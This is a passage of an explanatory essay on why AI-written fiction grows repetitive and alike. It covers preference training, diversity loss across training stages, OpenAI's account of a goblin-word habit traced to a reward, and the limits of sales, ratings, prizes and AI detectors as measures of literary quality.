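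To measure this more generally, Xu and colleagues cut stories into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each earlier point in the story, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked whether each contained a plot event similar to the one in the segment. The segment's score is

weighted average over earlier points of −log(share of continuations with a similar event),

with more weight on points early in the story. An event that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one that appears in a single continuation out of 20 scores 3.0. They tested 100 prompts, half from r/WritingPrompts and half from summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored clearly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. Llama 3's events also recurred in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in its own. Four readers rated how surprising the segments of nine Llama 3 stories were, and their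 average ratings correlated with the scores at 0.55.

The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an event with no echoes needs an arbitrary score. In the published examples that score is 13.82, which corresponds to a share of one in a million. Much of a story's score therefore depends on how many of its events have no echoes.

The comparison also shows only that models rarely produce the plots people write, not how often people would repeat each other. If 100 people finished Kafka's story, quite a few might also have the policeman give directions. Researchers could check this on r/WritingPrompts, where several people often answer the same prompt.

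### What a judge of one pair cannot see

Suppose a model sometimes ends the phone-call story with "It wasn't silence. It was goodbye," and six in ten readers prefer the story with this ending to the same story without it. They have read it once and find it neat, so their preference is right by their own taste.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate means a score lead of 0.405. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the ending by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that used the ending in 5% of its stories would then use it in 75%. Someone who asks for ten stories will probably find the same last lines in seven or eight of them, even though every reader chose honestly and without error. An ending that won every comparison would spread further.

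A second round of comparisons wouldn't correct this. In 56% of the new pairs, both stories would have the ending, so it wouldn't affect the choice. In about 38%, only one story would have it, and that story would still win six times in ten. A person who judges hundreds of pairs may tire of the ending and start to choose against it, but a model judge usually sees each pair with no record of earlier ones. Raychev's writer similarly ended up opening nearly every story with the same line.

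The repetition hurts people who use the model often or read what many others have made with it, but not a person who wants a single story. A training signal could account for this if the judge saw a whole set of stories instead of a pair, or if the developer rewarded something like Xu's score. That score is expensive, at about $7 and 910 model calls for a single 500-word story.

Sameness is sometimes desirable. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, point out that a model should give the same answer to a mathematical problem every time, but a user who asks for jokes will tire of a model that always starts with "knock, knock". They think researchers should measure variety according to the task, so that two stories with the same plot count as alike even if their words differ.

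### Different models, similar answers

Different models can give similar answers to the same request. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chats and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. It turned every answer into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

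Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, and they now caution that their pairs of unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline.

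Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, compared with 90.2% in Jiang's data. Only 3.3% of Jiang's answers used the weaver, so the second group was very small. The newer models compared time to a pickpocket in 16% of answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the river might be common in a human sample too, though the pickpocket perhaps would not be.

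Models with similar ideas can still have distinct styles. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters. Reinhart's team trained a program to identify which of six models, or a human, wrote a text, and it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

One way to preserve variety in training would be to give equally good answers equal scores. Jiang and colleagues tested whether automated judges do this by comparing their scores with 25 human ratings for each answer. Reward models and model judges matched the average rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that decline is inevitable in close cases, but a judge that scores two equally good answers differently will train a model to stop giving one of them.

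### Writers who use the models

Sameness can also spread to people's own writing. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers found those stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more alike than those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

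Models also change texts that people have already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models worked from each student's draft and an expert's comments on it. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could alter an argument. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude removed the "perhaps".

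In the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Abdulhai and colleagues report that extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. They assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, so the experiment doesn't establish that heavy use caused the neutrality.

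*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) looks for the effect outside experiments. Online texts varied less in the complexity of their language after ChatGPT launched, and the variation stayed lower where people used language models more. This evidence points the same way as the experiments but is weaker, because other things also changed on those sites over the same period.

### The same counts fit several causes

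Counting how often a habit appears in finished texts can't show where it came from, and researchers have proposed different origins for similar habits. Boggia attributes them to promotional writing on the web and to raters who like emphatic phrases, but didn't compare models from before and after post-training. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that untrained raters may be a cause. Clark and colleagues think that training on mathematics and code rewards models for packing information into few words. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be alike because they share training data or learned from each other's output. The origins of "delve", the em dash and one model's frequent mentions of goblins are also disputed.

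Developers know more about how they trained their models, but what they disclose is often too general to identify the cause of a model's writing flaws. In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 while it favoured other abilities. This could mean that OpenAI put too little effort into training the model to write, or that training it for other abilities damaged its prose, and counting the model's tics would not show which.

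## Tracing the habits to stages of training, and attempts to remove them

Outsiders can count a model's verbal habits, but its developer can also search the training data and rewards for their cause. OpenAI did this after its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the best-documented case of a writing habit traced to a training signal. However, it is OpenAI's report on its own models, and outsiders can't check the data behind it.

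### How the goblins spread

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the first clue to the source only after GPT-5.4, when it looked at which personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

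The instructions alone could explain some of that. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the ones with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

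The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common in samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some rewarded outputs contain the tic, and developers train the model to imitate those outputs, which makes it still more likely to produce the tic.

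Comparing outputs for the same task gives good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting is weaker, because two rates that rise together may have a common cause. A training run without the reward would settle this, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

If OpenAI is right about the loop, a habit can appear at a different training stage from the one that created it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 before and after imitation training might well have blamed that stage, although the habit started with a reward used to train an earlier model.

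### Variety after each stage

Researchers can't inspect OpenAI's training, but they can compare saved copies of open models. Most have studied the loss of variety rather than single tics. In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. GPT-4 rated the summaries written after reinforcement learning better, but the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The comparison started after imitation, so it didn't measure how much variety that stage had already removed.

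Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included the pretrained model in their study of Olmo 3, an open family with public copies from every stage of training. Each copy wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories for prompts from r/WritingPrompts. The main measure of variety was the average distance between the answers' vectors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used a similar measure on poems by Tulu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety remained.

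| Model family | After imitation | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3, poems only | 46% | 24% | – |

Imitation removed more percentage points of variety than DPO in all three families, but in Tulu 3 each stage removed about half of the variety present when it began.

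Instruct's developers started from the imitation-trained copy of the Think model, which had learned from the answers of only two other models. They trained it further on a broader set of examples from several sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62%. Imitation can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that whether imitation raises or lowers variety depends on the model and the data.

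This makes it harder to trace the narrowness to a single stage. Other language models wrote most of Olmo 3's examples, and those models had been post-trained themselves. If preference training had narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 could have picked up the narrowness by imitating them, much as GPT-5.5 may have picked up its habit of mentioning goblins.

Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the pretrained model's 16 attempts at a story amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the final models' 16 attempts to about 2.6. The Think model's stories became more alike in content while their wording became much more varied.

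A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the final models' stories over the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. These comparisons are easy to win, because a pretrained model often fails to write a story at all when someone asks for one. Some of the pretrained model's variety is also probably just bad writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could test for this by measuring variety among only the correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was still missing among correct answers, but on one coding test less than 10% was. Doing the same for stories would require first deciding which ones are good.

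They also tested copies of Olmo 3 that skipped imitation and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. These kept 93% of the pretrained model's variety on average and nearly all of it in stories. But GPT-4.1-mini rated their stories no better than the pretrained model's, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning on a reward for good fiction would preserve variety.

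### Do people prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If so, a preference pair rewards typicality along with quality, and even a perfect reward model would learn

score = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model),

where α measures the bias towards typical text. Since ideal training multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(score/λ), the biased score raises that probability to the power

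γ = 1 + α/λ,

apart from the effect of true quality. Suppose a model has three equally good endings for the phone-call story, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, training changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%. The commonest ending takes over, although no reader thinks it is better written than the others.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question and had the same score for correctness. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of those four, so that collection doesn't show what people prefer.

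These are mostly summaries and answers to questions, where predictable text may be clearer. The HelpSteer analysis also didn't adjust for length, which raters tend to reward and which can affect average predictability. The evidence for the same preference in fiction is slight and comes from Tutone's readers, who rated more predictable stories somewhat higher.

The measured bias also looks too small to explain the loss in long texts. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 to 0.65 from the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.001 on the total. With λ at 0.1, γ would be about 1.01, which has almost no effect. For a 20-token joke, γ would be about 1.3. A reward model might exaggerate the bias, as Singhal's did with a weak preference for length, but Zhang and colleagues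 didn't test this.

Two other results fit the theory poorly. The formula implies that a higher λ should preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, the summaries became both worse and less varied. Tulu 3 also lost more than half of its variety during imitation, before it had trained on any preference pairs. Typicality bias may well make models more alike, but it can't be the only cause.

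### "Delve" and the em dash

The dispute over particular words is similar. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward argue, based partly on an experiment in which people preferred versions of a text that contained words such as "delve", that learning from human feedback contributes to the overuse of such words. Mahapatra (2026) disagrees. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* compares four pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 24 features, including "delve into", headings and bullet points, and finds no statistically significant difference in any pair.

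That finding is weak evidence that post-training has no effect. Overuse increased in three of the four pairs. In OLMo, the average feature went from 8 times its rate in human text to 105 times. But a few features had extremely high values, and a test on only 24 features could easily miss a large change.

A better argument is that "delve into" was most common in a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, which used it about 178 times as often as the human comparison text. Preference training can't have put it there directly. But Mahapatra compared model-written formal essays on topics such as remote work with a broad sample of web pages, code and other documents, and people too may write "delve into" more often in essays than elsewhere. Llama 3.1's pretraining data also extends beyond the launch of ChatGPT, so the model may have learned the phrase partly from other models' writing.

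*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that the em dash habit begins in pretraining. Much of the text that models learn from uses Markdown, a simple way to format web text with symbols, including dashes for lists and divisions. Freeburg suggests that models learn to separate ideas with dashes, and that the em dash survives in ordinary prose because it is also normal punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

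Freeburg asked 12 models for essays on ten everyday topics, then asked again with an instruction to write plain paragraphs without Markdown. Headings and lists almost disappeared, but em dashes often remained.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | When told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
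| Human essays | 3.2 (range 0.3 to 17.1) | – |

The differences between models suggest that post-training largely determines how often they use em dashes. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 em dashes per 1,000 words when told not to use them.

The link to Markdown is much less certain. An instruction to avoid Markdown doesn't mention em dashes, so a model can keep using them and still obey it, wherever the habit came from. The only comparison with a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, found four em dashes in 8,186 words before post-training and none after it. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, because it can explain a high rate by saying post-training strengthened the habit and a low rate by saying post-training suppressed it. The programmer Sean Goedecke suggests that the habit came from the many nineteenth-century books in the training data. Another possibility is that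 raters think em dashes sound educated.

### How to tell the stages apart

Researchers could test these explanations with four copies of one pretrained model. Two would imitate stories by people, two would imitate stories by a post-trained model, and one copy from each pair would then go through preference training. If variety fell only in the copies that imitated a model, the cause would be the examples. If it fell only after preference training, even in the copy that had imitated people, the cause would be the preference choices or the training method. Repeating the preference stage with randomly chosen winners would separate those two, because random choices don't favor typical text.

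The researchers should also compare the results with stories many people wrote for the same prompts. A pretrained model is a poor standard for variety, since its output can be varied just because it is incoherent.

For a single tic, they could use OpenAI's method to check how often it appears in the imitation examples, and whether answers to the same request get higher ratings or rewards when they contain it. If "delve" is already overused in the imitation examples and the preferred answers contain it no more often than the rejected ones, the preference stage probably didn't cause the overuse. Outsiders can do this only when a developer publishes both the imitation examples and the preference data.

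### Removing a reward and filtering the data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's output after the personality was retired. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The company gives no figures for a model trained after the fix, and nobody reports whether the filtering made the writing better or worse. Someone also has to notice a tic before it can be filtered. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a careless filter could remove good writing.

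Training on a wider range of examples addresses variety more directly. The broader imitation data restored about 40% of the variety Olmo 3 Think had lost, but DPO then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that better data can slow the loss but may not prevent it.

### Rewarding variety in training

Other methods change what training rewards. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that alter preference training. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) favours answers that are both good and rare. Creative preference optimization (CrPO) adds novelty and surprise to the usual measure of answer quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents a third method, DARLING, which rewards variety and quality together in reinforcement learning.

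Suppose a model writes 16 versions of the phone-call story, and 12 of them end with "It wasn't silence. It was goodbye." Ordinary preference training could make that ending even more common. A method like DivPO would set aside the weak stories, then choose one with a different ending from those that remain, so the model would learn to use the common ending less.

This makes quality harder to measure. If readers compare one story from each model, the model with more variety may do slightly worse, because it uses the popular ending less often. Researchers therefore need to ask readers to judge sets of stories as well as single ones.

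The result also depends on who decides which rare stories are good. A model judge that overrates predictable writing would discard the best of the unusual stories, and one that mistakes strangeness for creativity would keep nonsense. Zephyr's imitation-trained copy made the second error when it rated scrambled text as more creative. High automatic scores for novelty and quality would not rule out either problem, so human readers should judge the results blind.

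Mahapatra tried rewarding uncertainty during pretraining, using four small models. At the strongest setting, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80, but the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 48 to 787. Mahapatra calls this the best balance of the four settings. No person or model judge rated the quality of the text, and a model this uncertain may well write nonsense.

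### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one and tells the model to give the probability of each. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

It might work because post-trained models can describe a range of answers better than they can choose from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a model should have picked evenly among several options, more than 94% of its answers were the same one. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for answers with probabilities leads it to reproduce the spread it learned in pretraining. The probabilities it gives are its own estimates, so they may be wrong.

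The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary requests, measured by the distances between their vectors. In a separate test, 30 people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
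| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for nearly all the gain, probably because the earlier jokes were in the model's context and it could avoid repeating them. For stories, the gain came only when the model also gave probabilities.

These people judged only variety, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality using rubrics for creative writing and humour. The basic version of the method lowered these scores somewhat, especially in smaller models, while versions that had the model reason first or work over several turns sometimes raised them in larger ones. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than chance when Fein and colleagues tested it on pairs of AI stories, so its scores are weak evidence that the method preserves quality. A reader also has to wait for five stories, or let a program choose one.

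In the published examples, Verbalized Sampling clearly improved the plots but changed the sentences less. When a model was asked in the ordinary way for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", it wrote three times about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. Two of these stories use the "not X, but Y" pattern that readers already associate with AI prose. The DJ's music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", and the sentence describing the star's death first denies a violent explosion.

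## Sales, ratings, prizes and engagement as measures of quality

Blind human readers can judge both variety and quality, but they are slow and expensive. Shops, review sites, prize juries and chat services already collect judgments of creative work, and developers could train on those records if they can get them. For example, a developer could quickly build preference pairs from sales figures by marking the better-selling of two stories as the chosen one. But buyers can see what other people are buying, so sales don't reflect only what each buyer privately thinks of a story.

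### Eight markets for the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how much people's choices of songs depend on what others have chosen. The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs from a list, rated each one they heard from one to five stars, and could then download it. An independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in each world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times.

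Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, and the inequality grew.

The worlds also produced different hits. For each song, the researchers calculated the average gap in market share between pairs of worlds. This gap was larger than the one between random halves of the independent group, so chance differences between listeners don't explain it. For example, Watts wrote in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

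Salganik and colleagues define a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group, mostly young listeners who didn't know each other's choices. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment therefore shows that sales can depart from people's independent taste, but not whether that taste was good.

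A real bestseller list comes from a single run of the market, which nobody can repeat. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger outside the experiment, where marketing and reviews add to it. They also note that people who know more about each other's choices seem to agree more, which makes a hit look inevitable afterwards. High agreement among buyers is therefore weaker evidence of shared taste than the same agreement among readers who chose alone. LitBench's labels come from Reddit votes, which may have the same weakness.

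Sales could still separate very good work from very bad work, since the best and worst songs mostly ended up where the independent group ranked them. They are much less useful for ranking two competent stories, which is the comparison training usually needs. A platform could get a better signal by hiding its counts from a random sample of visitors and recording only those visitors' choices.

### Seeing a work more often

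Popular works also get seen more often, which may itself make people like them. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested this in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003). People tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that appeared more often in books. He then showed students in a lecture course the less familiar paintings several times as often as the familiar ones, for a couple of seconds at a time and without comment. By the end of the course, the usual preference for the familiar paintings had largely disappeared.

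If exposure works like this in general, sales and taste reinforce each other. A book that gets an early lead appears in more shop windows, and readers come to like it because they keep seeing it. This is also a problem for Hume's test of time, since a work can keep pleasing people partly because publishers keep reprinting it.

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran, 2013) tested whether this also holds for bad paintings. It repeated the classroom method with Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whose work critics despise, and the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for Millais's paintings did not fall in the same way. Repeated exposure may therefore also give people time to notice what is wrong with a picture.

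This is close to Hume's prediction that florid beauty soon becomes tiresome, but the study compared Kinkade with only one other painter. The students may have tired of bad painting, or only of Kinkade's sugary colours, which some good painters also use. The paintings in Cutting's study were all by accomplished artists, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Ordinary ratings don't show whether readers' liking for a book changes over time, because most readers rate a book once. A developer who wanted to reward stories that readers still like later would have to ask the same readers again.

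### A prize changes who reads the book

*The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovács and Sharkey, 2014) used ratings from Goodreads, where millions of readers give books up to five stars. It compared 32 books that won major prizes between 2007 and 2011, including the Booker and the National Book Award, with 32 that were only shortlisted. According to Dawn, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a point in the two years after the prize, while the runners-up's average stayed the same.

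The text of a book doesn't change when it wins a prize, so the fall in ratings must come from its readers. Kovács and Sharkey used each reader's earlier ratings of similar books to predict how that reader would rate the new one. The predicted ratings were equal for future winners and losers before the announcement but lower for winners afterwards, because the prize had attracted people who wouldn't normally read or like that kind of book (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Kovács and Sharkey also found signs of a backlash against books that had become popular quickly. The negative effect of the prize vanished once they accounted for both changes.

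An average rating measures how well a book suits the people who chose to read it. A niche book with devoted readers can outscore a better book with a wide audience. A model trained with average ratings as labels might learn to write for readers who already know what they like. A developer with records of individual readers could correct for this by comparing each rating with the one predicted from that reader's past ratings. However, infoDOCKET's *Who Decides What Is Read on Goodreads* (2025), which summarizes a study of incentivized and sponsored reviews on the site, notes that platforms increasingly restrict access to such data. Such reviews are another reason to be cautious about using ratings as labels.

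### Stars against the canon

Researchers who study books statistically often treat sales or prizes as ground truth for quality. Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues observe in *Predicting Literary Quality* that this relies on some form of majority vote. Whether it matters which measure researchers choose depends on how closely the measures agree.

*Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 records for more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The table shows some of the averages.

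| Novels | Average Goodreads rating | Average number of US libraries holding a copy |
|---|---|---|
| All novels in the collection | 3.75 | 536 |
| By authors in the Norton literary anthologies | 3.74 | 688 |
| By authors often assigned in college English courses | 3.78 | 738 |
| Pulitzer Prize winners and finalists | 3.91 | 1,499 |
| On a national bestseller list | 3.94 | 1,291 |
| By authors who won romance awards | 4.09 | 1,078 |

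The measures fell into two loose groups. Ratings, numbers of ratings and library holdings tended to rise together. Anthologies, college reading lists and Penguin's classics series overlapped with each other but were much less closely related to the ratings. Feldkamp and colleagues interpret the groups as two perceptions of quality, one tied to the canon and one to popularity. The groups aren't fully separate, since bestsellers overlapped with the canon.

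Novels by canonical authors are rated lower than prizewinners, but about the same as the average novel in the collection. All the differences are small. The quarter-point a book loses after a prize is more than two-thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest ratings in the table. Romance authors may come first because people who pick up a romance usually know they like romances. The collection favours novels that many libraries hold, so it probably contains few really bad ones. This matters because people agree less when the clear cases are missing, as Hönekopp found with faces.

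Canon and popularity can differ even among ordinary readers. Goodreads users' own list of classics overlapped with the experts' choices, yet users of the site give those books only middling ratings. Joyce's *Ulysses* averages 3.75 stars, while *The Hunger Games* averages more than 4.3. A reader can believe that *Ulysses* is the greater book and still enjoy it less. Feldkamp and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch readers who agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was. A developer who collects only star ratings can't tell whether readers were judging a book's literary merit or their enjoyment of it.

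Readers' sense of what is literary may also depend on reputation. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) compares an earlier reader survey with ratings of short anonymous fragments from the same novels. It reports that without the authors' names, ratings of some thrillers rose and those of some literary novels fell substantially. In the earlier survey, people had justified low ratings with remarks such as "It's a suspense novel". But a fragment also hides the plot, so reputation may not account for the whole change.

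A developer could use ratings, canons or sales as a signal for what each one records, but none of them can stand in for quality in general. Ratings suit a service that recommends stories to people who already like the genre, and anthologies are a reasonable source of examples to imitate. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) notes that popularity, success and quality are hard to tell apart in any of these records.

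### Juries and the luck of the draw

Prize juries avoid some of these problems, because the judges don't choose what to read and usually decide before the public can influence them. But their verdicts can depend on chance. At the Queen Elisabeth music competition in Brussels, performers appear in random order over several days. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* finds that the final ranking depends on the day a musician performs, especially for pianists, and that those who play first do worse. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) also finds strong evidence of bias in the contests from 1956 to 1999.

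Pianists who score well in Brussels tend to have successful careers, perhaps because the jury recognizes talent, or because a high score itself helps. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002) used the running order to separate these explanations. A lucky place in the order raises a pianist's score without improving her playing, so if lucky pianists also do better later, the score itself must help. Using data from eleven competitions, they found that high scores do bring later success.

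A prizewinning book's survival in print decades later is weak evidence that the jury chose well, because the prize may have helped to keep it in print. Critics' campaigns can also raise an artist's later reputation, as Longhi's did for Caravaggio.

Experts may still be less prone to such accidents than the public. *Expert judgment versus public opinion* compares national finals of the Eurovision Song Contest and finds that factors unrelated to quality influenced juries less than public votes, though they influenced both. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing which song was best. But it detects only distortions identified in advance, and a jury could pass it and still have narrow taste.

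Order effects are easy to remedy by having each judge read the entries in a different random order, much as researchers show a model judge every pair in both orders.

### Two disputed prizes

Two short-story prizes in 2026 raised a different difficulty, because people disputed who had written the winning entries. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts unpublished stories, and its judges don't see the writers' names. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and then a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, and finally five regional winners. The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories in May.

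Some readers soon claimed that AI had written the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that Sharma Taylor, the judge for the region, called the language "sublime", while critics quoted lines such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" as nonsense. The AI detector Pangram flagged the whole story as AI-written. It also flagged stories by two other regional winners, one of whom had denied the allegation by the time of the report. Nazir denies using AI, and according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, he says that childhood memories inspired the story.

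The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) explains that the organizers hadn't used AI detectors because the tools make mistakes and giving them unpublished work would raise problems of consent. The Foundation instead interviewed the regional winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June, its director-general announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the organizers were "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Jamir Nazir then won the overall prize. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

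In October, the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing went to the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza for "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged the whole story except a quotation from another writer's poem. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), an Associated Press report of 14 October, quotes his denial. Kundizeza says he drew the story from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse, and that a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years. The organizers had put the prize under review but hadn't withdrawn it.

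Pangram's results are evidence, but it is hard to say how strong. It flagged none of the human passages in Chakrabarty's study, but their writers came mostly from elite writing programmes. Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. Kejera also reports that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, which flagged three. If these are the three from 2026, Pangram flagged none of the earlier winners, though they came from the same regions. But the earlier stories had been on *Granta*'s site for years, so Pangram's developers might have used some as examples of human prose. The Foundation's review relied on a different kind of evidence, which its statement describes but doesn't reproduce. The authorship of the flagged stories is still disputed.

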